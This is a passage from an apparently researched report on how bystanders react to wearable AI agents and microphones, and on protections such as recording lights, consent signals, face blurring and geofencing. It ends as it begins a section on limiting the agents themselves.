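O'Hagan and colleagues asked how people would feel about a stranger's headset altering their appearance to its wearer or removing them from view. Most respondents were neutral or unconcerned. When the wearer was a friend, nearly 70 per cent would allow altered appearance by default. The researchers suggest that Instagram and Snapchat filters have made this familiar, though some respondents still imagined cruel uses, such as blackface. Neither use changes anything outside the headset, so these results are weak evidence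 of how people would react to a wearable agent sending a message to their office.

Rixen and Colley, in *Consent in the Age of AR*, surveyed 148 people about displaying personal information about someone. People were less comfortable when augmented reality was involved, and less comfortable being the person described than the person viewing the information. Such a display is a step closer to an agent because the wearer learns something and may behave differently, but the information goes no further than the wearer.

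The strong refusals in Pittsburgh suggest that people would mind actions with consequences, since employers and insurers can cut someone's pay or raise a premium. I expect reactions to an agent to depend even more on whom the action serves. If a man's agent sends his friend a photo she asked for, she will probably be pleased, but she may be furious if it sends the same photo to her sister. An experiment that only compared agents that act with agents that record would average these reactions together and could easily find no difference.

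### Reasons people mind less

People are much more willing to accept a camera that analyses them if it has an assistive purpose. In Lee and colleagues' online study, people's agreement that blind people could use the camera scored 2.2 points, compared with 1.0 for anyone using it. The gap was wider in person, at 2.4 to 0.6. The device and its functions were identical, so people might object less to a blind person's camera that recognises faces than to a tourist's camera that only films.

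Goodwill towards blind users didn't extend to every function. Blind participants most wanted to know how far away people were, where they stood and whether they were looking at the wearer, but about 30 per cent of sighted participants would not have shared whether they were looking. One blind participant also wanted to know people's facial expressions, to avoid asking someone upset for help, but expressions were among the attributes that sighted people most wanted to withhold. The two groups agreed more about age, which blind participants cared about least.

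Some people welcome a record because they expect it to protect them. One commenter on the Looki described it as "basically a body cam", and another called it "anti-gaslighting tech". Most of these people were picturing themselves as the wearer. A partner recorded during an argument might feel differently, so the commenters' approval is poor evidence of what bystanders want.

Resignation could hide a real difference between objections to recording and objections to identification. Someone who believes that companies "already have everything", as another commenter put it, may rate both as equally unimportant, so a survey would show no extra objection to being identified. Many Chinese-language comments treated AI surveillance as inevitable. But people may not simply get used to it. Over the ten days, the Pittsburgh participants became less surprised by the scenarios but more likely to refuse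 them.

Bystanders on the street also seldom know what a device can do. In *SpeechLess* (2026), eight people wore Ray-Ban Metas for at least six hours a day for a week, and five reported that bystanders had wrongly thought they were recording. Even if people object more to identification and action than to recording, a bystander who assumes that every pair of glasses is filming will object to an agent and to an idle camera in the same way.

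## Whether audio-only operation eases acceptance

An agent without a camera can't film anyone, so it avoids most of the complaints people made about smart glasses in 2026. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may get used to always-on audio before always-on video. They point out that audio saves battery and fits in smaller devices, and that many of their tasks, such as email briefings and calendar checks, didn't need a picture. They say it is an open question whether dropping the camera would make an agent more socially acceptable.

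Battery life and size are good reasons for manufacturers and wearers to start with audio-only devices, but they give bystanders no reason to object less.

The VisionClaw logs show that an agent can do a lot without a camera. About 61 per cent of the 555 requests, or roughly 340, did not use it, and the software already has an audio-only mode for long outings and poor connections. But most of the paper's examples that concern other people did not need a camera either. Saving the casual conversation took only sound, and the searches about a colleague and about the next person to meet started from an email and a calendar. The four researchers mostly used the camera for posters, receipts, meals and groceries, so with microphones alone they could still have kept the notes on their colleagues.

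### What the microphone still picks up

Removing the camera rules out face recognition, covert beach videos and footage from bedside tables. It also keeps almost everyone who says nothing out of the recording. An audio-only device would record nothing of the woman who walked past the bakery window, except perhaps her footsteps.

| What the device could learn about a bystander | With camera and microphone | With the microphone only |
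|---|---|---|
| Face, body, clothes | Yes | No |
| Papers and screens | Yes | Only what someone reads aloud |
| The place | From the picture and the background noise | From the background noise, such as hospital announcements |
| What she says | Yes | Yes |
| Her name | From a badge, a face match or speech | From speech, or from the wearer's calendar and email |
| Her mood | From face and voice | From voice |
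| Age, gender, ethnicity | From looks and voice | From voice |
| Health | From looks, speech and coughs | From speech and coughs |

A microphone also picks up some people a camera misses. The camera on a pair of glasses faces forward, but a microphone also picks up sound from behind the wearer and around corners. Bystanders can turn their faces away from a camera, but the only way to avoid a microphone is to stop talking or leave.

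*Voice identification* means recognising a person by the sound of their voice. As with faces, software converts a sample to a string of numbers and compares it with stored ones. *FeatureSense* (Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues, 2025) notes that this typically takes a large database of voices, which makes it harder than guessing a speaker's age or gender. This protects strangers more than friends, because an agent worn to ten lunches with the same woman has plenty of samples of her voice and can learn her name the first time somebody uses it.

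Developers also have an ordinary reason to tell speakers apart. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory assistant for phones and web browsers that splits each recording by speaker, a step called *diarization*, because people searching their memories often want to know who said something.

Chhaglani and colleagues showed that software could still infer age, gender and ethnicity from audio after other researchers' techniques had masked the speech. Their own method gives an app a few coarse measurements of the sound instead of the sound itself. This reduced the leakage of such traits by 60.6 per cent compared with existing techniques, and software could still recognise everyday noises with 81 to 97 per cent accuracy, depending on the test. The method would suit a cough counter or a siren detector, but it wouldn't help with an agent that has to understand speech, and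 they didn't design it for one.

### A remark from the next table

Suppose the man in the bakery swaps his camera glasses for a pair with only microphones, running an agent built like VisionClaw. While he eats with his friend, a woman behind him, whose companion calls her Marta, says that she is leaving the council's planning office on Friday and hasn't told her boss. The man isn't listening, but his friend overhears and mentions it to him a minute later. He tells the agent, "Save that conversation to memory."

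Because the session is running, the agent already has the words, and it writes a note that Marta from the planning office is resigning on Friday. Then the wearer asks, "Who's Marta in planning?" The agent searches the council's website, finds a staff page listing one Marta, and adds her surname, job title and email address to the note, which now links her secret to her full name.

None of this needs a camera, and one wouldn't have helped because Marta was sitting behind him. VisionClaw's wearers did each half separately, and the paper doesn't report anyone combining them, although nothing in the design prevents it.

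Background noise might make audio-only agents easier to accept by limiting what they pick up about bystanders. In a busy bakery, a remark from the next table could reach the model garbled or not at all. Names are especially prone to error because the software has to guess the spelling from the sound. If a planning office employs a Marta and a Martha, the agent may attribute one woman's resignation to the other, a mistake that a camera pointed at a name badge could have prevented. So an audio-only agent would probably identify fewer bystanders than one with a camera, but it might get a larger share of those identifications wrong.

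People who talk in cafés know that the next table may overhear them, but they expect those listeners to forget, or at least not to look them up. If someone at that table wears an always-on audio agent, the recipient is the same person who could have overheard them anyway, but under contextual integrity, the terms on which that person gets the information have changed.

### Recording only the wearer

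An audio device would protect bystanders' speech if it recorded only its wearer. In 2024, researchers built a wearable called MeMic that is intended to do this. Its microphone is off by default and turns on only while a motion sensor against the throat detects vibrations from the wearer's voice. A light shows when it is recording. Software that recognises the wearer's voice could do a similar job, but it usually has to record everybody first to decide whose voice to keep.

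Twelve people tried the necklace version in a laboratory while reading aloud, moving about and listening to recorded speech. Its errors added up to 9 per cent of the time they spent speaking, mostly from recording while the wearer was silent.

The researchers then tested acceptability online with 168 people, of whom 150 passed the attention checks. Each person watched one of two versions of a video about someone wearing a MeMic pendant. In one, the pendant's light came on only when the wearer spoke. In the other, it stayed on, and the narrator explained that the microphone ran continuously. Viewers then rated 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and the two groups' ratings differed significantly on three.

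| Statement | Records only the wearer | Records continuously |
|---|---|---|
| The device raises privacy issues | 4.76 | 5.08 |
| Wearing it could be considered inappropriate | 3.79 | 4.39 |
| People would not be offended by it | 3.43 | 2.82 |

People were also more likely to say they would wear the self-recording version around other people. The gains were small, however. The overall scores differed significantly only after the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes to technology, and even the self-recording pendant scored well above the midpoint on privacy issues.

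The 5.08 score is more informative about the audio conjecture, because viewers agreed strongly that the pendant raised privacy issues even though it had no camera. The study didn't test a version with a camera, so it can't show whether one would have scored worse. Viewers were also largely judging the pendant as something they might wear, and nobody asked them to imagine sitting opposite someone wearing it.

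Viewers liked a pendant with a light best, followed by the same pendant without a light, a behind-the-neck design and glasses. The light lowered the pendant's privacy rating from 4.94 to 3.74, a difference nearly four times as large as the one between recording only the wearer and recording everyone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the same people rated both pendants and may have exaggerated the contrast. Still, viewers seem to have cared at least as much about being able to see that the device was recording as about whose voice it recorded.

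In *Privacy Preserving Continuous Speech Recording using Throat Microphones*, Schneegans, Simmon and Beigl (2022) tested a similar idea under harder conditions. They used a throat microphone, which picks up vibrations through the skin, to control when sound from an ordinary microphone was let through. Sixteen people played a collaborative game in pairs and in groups of four, which produces quick, overlapping talk that is hard to filter. Each wearer set their own threshold for letting sound through.

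| | In pairs | In groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's speech wrongly recorded | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Wearer's own speech wrongly dropped | 33% | 47% |

Wearers could reduce one error only by increasing the other. When the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, both were 23 per cent in pairs and 30 per cent in groups. Results also varied a lot between people. If the bakery friend talks for fifteen minutes, the device would capture about 16 seconds of her speech at an error rate of 1.8 per cent, but nearly two minutes at 12.7 per cent, the worst result in pairs. Both filters also let a bystander through when she talks over the wearer.

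Schneegans and colleagues add that even a perfect filter wouldn't guarantee privacy, because wearers talk about the people they are with. If the man in the bakery says to his friend, "You're due in May? Congratulations!", his words alone reveal her pregnancy.

Filtering out other people's speech also makes some devices much less useful. It would suit a speech coach, a mood tracker or an agent that only takes commands from its wearer. But Liu Shanshan's captions consist of other people's words, and a memory aid for someone with dementia is most useful when it records things like a doctor's instructions about a dose.

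### What people who wear microphones report

The most encouraging results come from people who wore the microphone themselves. MIT Media Lab's *Memoro* is a memory assistant that continuously captures audio through a headset and answers spoken questions about past conversations. Ten people aged 60 to 86 used the second version in daily life for ten days. They recorded over 140 hours of speech and used the memory functions more than 460 times, for tasks such as tracking appointments and preparing for sensitive conversations. The researchers concluded that when the assistant is useful often enough, older adults come to see continuous recording as "integral" rather than intrusive.

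The ten wearers changed their minds because the recording kept being useful to them, and that reason doesn't carry over to the people around them. A neighbour who drops in for tea gets nothing from it. A husband who no longer has to answer the same question six times a day does benefit and might well come round too, but the Media Lab's account covers only the wearers.

*WSCoach* (Zhang, Janaka and colleagues, 2025) tested a speech coach on glasses with microphones and speakers. When the wearer used a filler word or a swear word from a personal list, the glasses played a very short sound. The software discarded the audio at once, yet three of the twelve people who used it worried that it might process something sensitive. One user was uneasy about wearing it around friends and family because it might pick up private parts of their conversations. Six of the twelve thought a phone app that records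 whole conversations was more invasive, because someone could store the recordings and access them later.

Zhang and colleagues chose glasses because they considered them more socially acceptable than a phone or earphones, which can look rude in conversation. Four of the twelve users also wanted subtler sounds so that others wouldn't notice. Glasses and subtler sounds make the device harder to detect, which makes it easier for wearers to use but leaves the people they talk to less aware of it.

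Since 2001, psychologists have used the Electronically Activated Recorder, a small device that participants clip to their clothes and that typically records 30 seconds of sound every twelve and a half minutes. In Manson and Robbins (2017), *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, students in Los Angeles wore one for three days. California is one of the states where everyone in a private conversation must agree to a recording, so the students wore a button, 5.5 centimetres across, with a picture of a microphone and the words "This conversation may be recorded."

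The 72 students in the analysis reported that the recorder had little effect on the behaviour of people around them, with an average rating of 1.8 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal). The study came up in under 2 per cent of the recorded conversations. The results were much the same as in an earlier study without a button. Oddly, the students with the button didn't think the people around them were any more aware of the recorder.

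This is the best evidence that people will put up with an openly worn microphone, and it matches the calm reception of the lanyard cameras in Indiana. But the recorder covered only about 5 per cent of the day, fed no AI model and took no action based on what it recorded. University researchers ran the study, which gave the people nearby someone to trust. As in Indiana, the reports of companions' reactions came from the students wearing the device. The students could review and delete their clips before any researcher listened, but the friends whose voices were on those clips could not.

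*Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026) notes that logs from continuous listening inevitably capture colleagues, family and strangers who haven't consented. To avoid this problem, it takes its test material from an already published dataset and a simulated community, so it doesn't test how real bystanders react. An earlier paper, *Exploring Privacy Concerns about Personal Sensing*, asked how, or even whether, users of an app that continuously records raw audio could get consent from other people it might capture.

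### Smart speakers

Millions of homes already contain an always-on microphone in a smart speaker, but that may not mean people will accept one on a necklace. According to Jawaid and colleagues' summary of research on smart-speaker owners, owners' worries are vague and match poorly with what the speakers actually do, and owners respond by muting the speaker or moving it to another room.

A visitor can't do either without asking the host, which may feel like an accusation. Still, the visitor has some advantages over Marta, because the speaker sits on a shelf in plain view, normally waits for a wake word, and stays behind when the visitor goes home. Someone who wears a pendant brings it to the guest's house too. Acceptance of smart speakers is therefore fairly weak evidence about wearables, even where owners are content.

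### Sound against pictures

Few studies have asked the same people about both sound and pictures. O'Hagan and colleagues did, but the fixed order of their questions could partly explain any difference between the answers.

A cleaner comparison comes from an August 2014 survey of 1,782 American internet users, reported in *Information Disclosure Concerns in The Age of Wearable Computing* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2016). Participants imagined owning a head-worn device called the Cubetastic3000, a made-up name chosen to keep their feelings about Google Glass out of the answers. Each person rated how upset they would be in six random scenarios, drawn from a set covering 72 kinds of data, in which an app learned something about them and shared it without asking. On average, 78 per cent of people would be "very upset" about video, 76 per cent about photos and 67 per cent about audio.

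People minded audio less than video, by about eleven percentage points, but two thirds still chose the strongest answer on the scale for audio. Part of the gap reflects the scenarios, since the video ones included the owner undressed and the owner typing a PIN at a cash machine. A recording of someone undressing is worse on video, but a recording of someone confiding in a friend could easily be about as bad in either form.

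Who received the data made a bigger difference than whether it was sound or video. Across all kinds of data, 42 per cent of respondents would be very upset if it went only to the app's server, against 69 per cent if it went to friends and 75 per cent if it went to work contacts. An agent that sends a remark to the speaker's office might therefore upset people more than a camera whose pictures never reach another person. But respondents were imagining their own data on their own devices, and the survey did not ask how they would feel about appearing in someone else's data.

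### The Friend pendant

The Friend pendant, which has a microphone and no camera, drew more public hostility than any other audio-only device. In September 2025 its maker began a New York subway advertising campaign that cost more than $1 million, and New Yorkers wrote all over the posters. The founder, Avi Schiffmann, said he had expected this and left plenty of white space for it.

Some of the graffiti was about surveillance, but a lot of it was about loneliness. It told readers to find real friends or accused the company of profiting from people who had none. Those complaints don't concern bystanders, and a phone chatbot that didn't listen to people nearby would probably have drawn them too. Most of the people who wrote on the posters had probably never sat next to someone wearing the pendant, so they were reacting to the advertisement and the idea of the device.

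The Limitless Pendant provoked no similar backlash, although its searchable transcripts are arguably worse for bystanders than a device that chats to its owner. But it also wasn't advertised with posters all over the subway. The reaction to the subway campaign shows that leaving out the camera won't protect a product from public anger if people dislike its purpose. It is poor evidence of how much people mind microphones, and a company that read the graffiti as a privacy complaint might fix the wrong problem.

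### Where dropping the camera would help

Audio-only operation should help most where people worry about how they look and say little. In the gym, where bystanders in Wang and colleagues' survey worried most, a device that can't take pictures would miss most of what could embarrass someone on a treadmill. It would help less in a hospital, because patients describe their symptoms aloud. A bakery assistant would benefit a lot, since he says much the same few sentences to every customer and the device couldn't read his name badge. A friend who talks with the wearer for half an hour would gain almost nothing, because the conversation itself is the sensitive part.

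Bystanders also have to be able to tell that a device is using only audio. VisionClaw's audio-only mode runs on Ray-Ban Metas, which still have a visible lens, and people opposite have no way of knowing that the camera is idle. They may assume that it is recording, as some bystanders did in the *SpeechLess* study. Glasses built without a camera, like Meta's camera-free pair, have no lens, though a bystander would have to look closely or know the model to tell. Smaller devices won't necessarily reassure bystanders, since they can have cameras too. *VueBuds* (2026) describes wireless earbuds with cameras, and ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026) mentions reports that Apple could add cameras to future AirPods.

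Bystanders' exposure also depends on what the agent does with the sound. An agent that discards everything except the wearer's commands exposes them to little more than a phone call would, but one that stores a whole lunch conversation and can search for anyone named in it exposes them to most of what a camera agent could do. Bystanders who relax because they see no lens may also say more in front of it.

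When an agent needs to hear other people, audio-only capture makes it easier than video does to ask for their consent. A microphone mostly picks up people within a couple of metres, and many of them are talking to the wearer, who can ask them, whereas a camera on a busy street captures hundreds of people the wearer will never speak to. For example, a man with a failing memory can tell his doctor that his pendant is on, and she can say no. But he can't ask a bystander beforehand if he doesn't know she is there until the agent has heard her.

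## Recording lights, consent signals and automatic protection

When a wearer can't ask everyone within range, bystanders depend on protections built into the device or the place. Designers have tried telling bystanders when a device is recording, letting them refuse, and protecting them automatically. Most of these protections are for cameras and may not stop an agent from looking people up, keeping notes or sending messages. A few newer proposals restrict the agent itself.

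### Lights, sounds and phone alerts

The recording light most people will encounter is on Meta's glasses. According to Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair*, it blinks briefly for a photo and throughout a video. The glasses switch off the camera if they detect that someone has covered or damaged the light.

In Wang and colleagues' Chinese survey, only 41.3 per cent of bystanders and 35.3 per cent of wearers thought such lights were sufficient. The table shows how many people gave each reason for finding them inadequate.

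| Problem with the light | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| It is small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| The wearer can block it | 41.3% | 30.6% |
| It is hard to see in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| It means nothing to people who don't know about it | 37.5% | 43.5% |

The survey's ratings of the lights are probably too favorable. Before answering, respondents saw labelled photographs of where the light is and read an explanation of what it means, information that a shopper in a mall doesn't have. People who knew the glasses better rated the lights somewhat higher, but even current and former users rated them only around the middle of the scale.

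A sound was the most popular addition among bystanders (72 per cent wanted one, as did 59 per cent of wearers). Bystanders were more likely than wearers to want an alert sent to their phones (41 per cent against 25 per cent), while wearers were more likely to favour a spoken warning from the wearer (60 per cent against 35 per cent). A spoken warning requires no new technology, but it depends on wearers being considerate, and Security.org's poll of American owners gives little reason to trust that they will be.

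A recording sound could alert bystanders who are not looking at the glasses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* that Meta has rejected this option, arguing that a shutter noise loud enough for bystanders to hear would be impractical on glasses. With a phone alert, the glasses would signal over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi that they are recording, so that nearby phones can show a message. In a crowded café, people would learn from the message that somebody was recording, but not necessarily who.

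Some wearers have disabled the recording light, and other people have advertised this service on Facebook Marketplace. In July 2026 Meta announced an update for its second-generation glasses that shuts off the camera when the light has been tampered with, and said it was removing the advertisements. A later update stops a recording if the wearer covers the light partway through, according to Tom's Guide's *Less pervert-y*. *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026) reports Meta's estimate that owners have tampered with less than 0.1% of all pairs sold.

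Based on the sales figures given earlier, a tenth of a per cent would be about 12,000 pairs. That overall rate is a poor measure of the risk to women in the pick-up videos, because men who secretly film strangers have the most reason to tamper.

People can also distrust a recording light that works. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses laptop owners who tape over their webcams because they have heard that hackers can turn the camera on without its light. They trust the tape because they understand how it blocks the view, and nobody can remove it remotely. The paper is about people's own devices, but a sliding lens cover on glasses could give bystanders the same assurance. A cover would not work for a microphone, since sound passes through and around it.

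### Why a capture light says nothing about a search

Meta's glasses turn on their recording light only for photos and videos that the wearer keeps or streams. The light stays off when the wearer asks Meta AI about something in view and the glasses briefly use the camera to answer. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) argues that if the light blinked for every AI interaction, people would get used to it and stop noticing it when someone was taking pictures. Meta says it instead blurs faces and number plates in images taken for AI questions and doesn't save the images to the wearer's gallery.

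The argument about habit is reasonable, since people soon stop noticing a light that blinks all through lunch. But leaving the light off means that bystanders can't take an unlit light as a sign that the camera is idle. Meta's promise about the gallery covers only the wearer's copy, and Komando reported that Meta may keep the image.

Changing when the light comes on wouldn't solve the larger problem, because an agent can look people up while the camera is off. When the man in the bakery asked who Marta in planning was, his agent needed only what the microphone had heard and the council's website. If he photographs his friend at lunch, with the light blinking as it should, and asks his agent about her employer that evening, she won't be there to see any signal.

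One design that Wang and colleagues examined uses a ring of lights around the lens, with white for video, green for AI and orange for livestreaming. A green light would tell the friend that an AI model was running, but with an agent like VisionClaw it would stay green for the whole session, whether the model was reading a menu, looking her up or waiting for an instruction. To tell her about a search, the device would have to send her a message.

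Meta may make its recording light even less useful. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a *Financial Times* report that the company is testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that the wearer could later ask what had happened. Executives have discussed leaving the light off during this recording, though the plans could change, and Meta doesn't comment on prototypes. Neither Meta nor the wearer could go back to the raw footage. This would prevent the covert clips that the light was meant to warn people about, but the wearer could still ask the glasses what a bystander had said.

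### Letting bystanders refuse

Knowing about a recording isn't much use to someone who can't prevent it. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees asked, "I know, but can I stop it?"

Researchers have designed several ways for bystanders to refuse or consent to recording. Glasses with gesture recognition can treat an open palm as refusal and a thumbs-up as consent. A bystander can also carry an infrared emitter or ultrasonic beacon, or wear clothing with a printed code, to signal cameras not to record. An app on her phone can broadcast a standing preference. A more elaborate system would send her phone a request to allow or deny each recording.

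*BLINDSPOT* (2025) offers bystanders a choice of signals. One needs no equipment, another uses a cheap light emitter, and the most expensive uses an ultra-wideband tag, a small radio. The camera device receives the signal, finds the bystander's face in the video and blurs or unblurs it as requested. It does this before storing or sending the video, so the bystander doesn't have to trust a company to blur it later. The system protects only faces, so a recording would still contain the unaltered voice of someone who signalled a refusal.

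A gesture such as a raised palm works only if the camera is already on and the bystander has noticed the glasses, which some of the café customers in Seattle had not. Markers and broadcasts avoid this because they work all the time, but people have to prepare them before they go out. Visible markers also draw attention to people who want less of it.

Most of these systems need the camera's manufacturer to cooperate, since a device that ignores the signal can keep recording. Wearable infrared lights that dazzle the camera, as in a prototype called FacePET, work without the manufacturer's cooperation, but few people will wear them in everyday life.

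In principle, a bystander's refusal could cover more than pictures. A broadcast preference is data, so it could include "don't look me up" or "don't keep notes about me", and the wearer's agent could check it before every tool call that concerns her. But the agent would need to recognise her whenever her name came up, perhaps weeks later, so honouring her refusal to be identified would require giving the wearer's device a lasting way to identify her.

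### Blurring and places where capture is off

Automatic systems try to protect people who haven't noticed they are being recorded. Some blur every face the wearer doesn't have permission to record. BystandAR, a prototype for augmented-reality headsets, uses the wearer's gaze and the direction of sounds to work out who the wearer is interacting with, and protects everyone else. It would therefore protect a passer-by but not a friend the wearer is talking to.

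Other systems switch the camera off. One prototype, PrivacEye, closes a mechanical shutter when the wearer's eye movements suggest that the situation is private. *Geofencing* uses GPS or Wi-Fi to disable recording in certain places, such as changing rooms. GPS can't distinguish one floor of a building from another, so a geofence that relies on it might miss the changing room or switch off the camera in the café above.

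Blurring faces prevents identification only from the face. A shop assistant's name badge stays readable, and the agent can still infer things from his voice, remember things about him and send them to others. Geofencing protects bystanders better while it applies, provided it also turns off the microphone. Neither measure stops the agent from searching for a name it already has.

### Twelve protections and ten pairs of judges

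To compare such ideas, Wang and colleagues screened 127 papers, kept 70, and chose twelve protections that were on sale or existed as prototypes. They then interviewed ten pairs for about two hours each. Each pair included a researcher or designer who works on how people use technology and someone who had used camera glasses, nearly always for at least three months.

The participants looked at descriptions, pictures and mock-ups, and scored each protection from 1 to 7 for privacy, convenience, transparency and social acceptability. They discussed their scores with their partners and then chose the best protections for public, semi-public and private or sensitive places. No one took part as a bystander, so the researchers, who were all in their twenties, had to stand in for bystanders.

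The last column of the table describes what each design would do about an agent, which the participants were not asked to judge.

| Protection | How it works | Effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of lights | Colours distinguish video, AI and livestreaming | Shows that AI is on, but not what it is doing |
| Sounds | A shutter noise for photos, a spoken announcement for video | None beyond announcing capture |
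| Outward display | A small screen shows the recording status | None beyond announcing capture |
| Phone alert | The glasses tell nearby phones that they are recording | None beyond announcing capture |
| Gestures | An open palm refuses, a thumbs-up agrees | Can stop a recording, but not a search |
| Markers | An emitter, code or beacon means "do not record" | Can stop a recording, but not a search |
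| Broadcast preferences | A phone app sends out the bystander's wishes | Could cover searches and notes if agents obeyed |
| Permission requests | The bystander allows or denies a request on her phone | Could cover any act that the agent asks about |
| Face blurring | Software hides faces during recording | Prevents identification by face |
| Geofencing | Location switches off recording | Stops new capture there, but not use of old notes |
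| Watermarks | Each recording carries a device number and time | Helps to trace a posted clip, but not a search |
| Face matching | Platforms tell registered people when they appear in uploads | Covers posted pictures only |

Geofencing did best, with privacy scores of 6.8 from the researchers and 6.0 from the users. Face blurring scored 5.6 and 5.4, respectively. Permission requests scored similarly on privacy, at 5.6 and 5.8, but users gave them only 2.6 for convenience. The groups disagreed about the ring of lights, which users scored at 5.7 for effectiveness and researchers at 3.9.

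Wang and colleagues identified four trade-offs from the discussions and named them visibility versus disruption, empowerment versus burden, protection versus agency, and accountability versus exposure.

Lights, sounds and displays that are discreet enough for wearers to like are easy to miss, while more noticeable ones spoil the moment. One user called a loud announcement during photography "so awkward", and another wouldn't buy glasses with an outward-facing display. Phone alerts scored highest of these designs for privacy, at 5.05, but only 3.45 for social acceptability. Agents make the problem harder. One announcement per photo may be tolerable, but VisionClaw often ran several tools for a single request, which could mean several announcements.

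Refusal signals involve a trade-off between *empowerment and burden*, because bystanders have to do some work to gain control. Participants thought this unfair to people who hadn't chosen the device, and one likened wearable markers to "victim-blaming". A user pointed out that at a tourist site he might have to negotiate with a hundred people and would miss the picture. Another thought that people should tell the wearer not to record them. That would work for a friend, but a shop assistant would have to say it to a customer.

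Automatic protection limits what the wearer can do, a tension called *protection versus agency*. Some participants saw devices with mandatory limits as "deliberately crippled products", though several would accept a ban on recording for everyone in places such as bathrooms. Blurring also uses power, and one user's glasses already ran out of battery after four ten-minute videos. Software can't always tell whom the wearer means to film. Blurring also protects bystanders more than it reassures them, because they can't see that the device is hiding their faces.

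The fourth trade-off, *accountability versus exposure*, concerns what happens after a recording exists. Watermarks would require wearers to register under their real names. Face matching would require people who worry about being filmed to upload their faces to the platforms, creating what one researcher called "an extremely dangerous dataset".

The study showed mock-ups to only twenty people, so it can't establish how common these objections are, and talking in pairs may have pushed participants towards agreement. The interviews are more useful for showing how preferences vary by place. For public places, 80 per cent of participants chose the ring of lights, and no user chose gestures. One researcher explained that other measures were impractical because there are "just too many people". Participants chose the light because it was practical, though many of them doubted that it worked. Support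 for sounds, permission requests and broadcast preferences was higher in places like offices. In sensitive places such as gyms and changing rooms, 60 to 70 per cent chose geofencing.

For gatherings at home, participants relied on trust, and one researcher said that among friends "filming is no big deal". The survey gives reason to doubt this, because bystanders and wearers differed most in their level of concern at the private party.

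Wang and colleagues propose glasses that change their protections with the setting. In a park, the glasses would use a ring of lights and add blurring as the crowd grew. In a meeting, they would apply preferences that coworkers had set beforehand, and they would stop recording at the door of a changing room. Nobody has built or tested this system. To recognize each setting, the glasses would need to collect additional data, such as location and crowd density, in order to limit what they record.

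### Blurred unless she agrees

With refusal signals, recording is allowed until someone objects. SITARA, a prototype described in *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (Khawaja, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), instead hides each person's face unless they consent. The research group SYSNET-LUMS has published SITARA's code and documentation as *Consent-Driven Privacy for Smart Glasses*.

1. On the wearable device, software finds each face and marks *landmarks* such as the corners of the eyes. It blurs the area, encrypts the original pixels, and encrypts a faceprint. To save power, it runs the full face search on only some frames and tracks movement between them.
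2. On the wearer's phone, software can draw an artificial face over the blur. This face follows the landmarks, so the video shows someone talking and turning, but not the real person.
3. If the wearer wants the real face back, the phone sends the encrypted faceprint and key to a *trusted third party*, an outside service that handles consent. The service decrypts the faceprint, compares it with those in its database, and looks for a match. If the matching person agrees, it returns the key and the phone restores the face.

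The researchers tested the first two stages on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, rather than on glasses. They measured the blurring on 16,500 labelled frames they had filmed with Ray-Ban Meta hardware and compared it with EgoBlur, an existing face-blurring tool.

| Measure | SITARA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or how many of the faces present the software finds | 95.3% | 97.4% (EgoBlur) |
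| Recall with five faces in view | 91.7% | 96.9% (EgoBlur) |
| Energy used, blurring only | 67 joules | 40 joules (no protection) |
| Energy used, blurring and artificial faces | 112 joules | 40 joules (no protection) |
| Processing time, blurring only | 13.7 s | 10.0 s (no protection) |
| Processing time, blurring and artificial faces | 22.9 s | 10.0 s (no protection) |

SITARA was slightly better than EgoBlur at avoiding false alarms, but recall matters more to bystanders because a missed face exposes them, while a false alarm only blurs something that isn't a face. If the misses were spread evenly through a 30-frame-per-second video, a face would be visible in one or two frames every second, and one clear frame may be enough for a face search. The true exposure is probably lower, because this kind of score also falls when the software finds a face but outlines it badly.

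Crowds also increase energy use, which rose from 50 joules with no faces in view to 243 with five. The device would therefore use the most energy on a busy street, where the most strangers need protection.

SITARA's artificial faces scored worse than those of a standard face-swapping program on all five measures of quality, and were about twice as far off on three of them. The abstract's description of them as competitive with the best existing methods is therefore generous. However, SITARA had the harder task, because the standard program worked from the real face and SITARA had only a blurred one.

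SITARA's main advantage is that it protects bystanders even if they don't know it exists. Its main weakness is the consent stage, which the researchers only simulated by matching faceprints against a local set of images. A real service would need the faceprints of everyone it might ask for consent, which would create the kind of database that worried the interviewees. With millions of people enrolled, it would also make false matches. If it asked the wrong person and they said yes, the wearer would get the face of a bystander who had not agreed.

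In *See Me If You Can* (Khawaja, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), most of the same team interviewed nine wearers and nine bystanders about such a system. All were recruited through a university group, and the wearers had a pair of camera glasses for a week before the interviews. Participants recorded short videos, saw blurred and artificial-face versions, and tried the consent interface.

Bystanders considered protection by default a right and wanted the system to hide even more. Wearers liked having a legitimate way to record but found the results visually limiting, and they wanted to turn the protection off in some settings. SYSNET-LUMS suggests that protection could be optional in a wearer's home and compulsory in public, which would help passers-by but not guests in a home where the wearer had turned it off.

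The interviews also raised the problem of *consent fatigue*, in which people get so many requests that they stop considering them. Standing preferences would reduce the number of requests. Another difficulty is that a bystander needs to know where and when someone filmed her before she can decide whether to consent, but every such detail also passes through the third party. The group proposes showing her a few details at first and letting her ask for more.

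The participants were reacting to a demonstration and knew they were in a study, so their reactions don't show how many strangers would answer a request or how many wearers would leave the system on.

SITARA addresses identification from images of faces. Its three stages don't alter sound, so an agent could still keep half an hour of the friend's conversation. The wearer also already knows the friend's name, so hiding her face wouldn't stop his agent from searching for her or sending an invitation to her office.

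### Limits on the agent itself

Developers could instead restrict what an agent does with the information. They might make it refuse to identify strangers, leave other people out of its memory, or ask before it does anything about a person.

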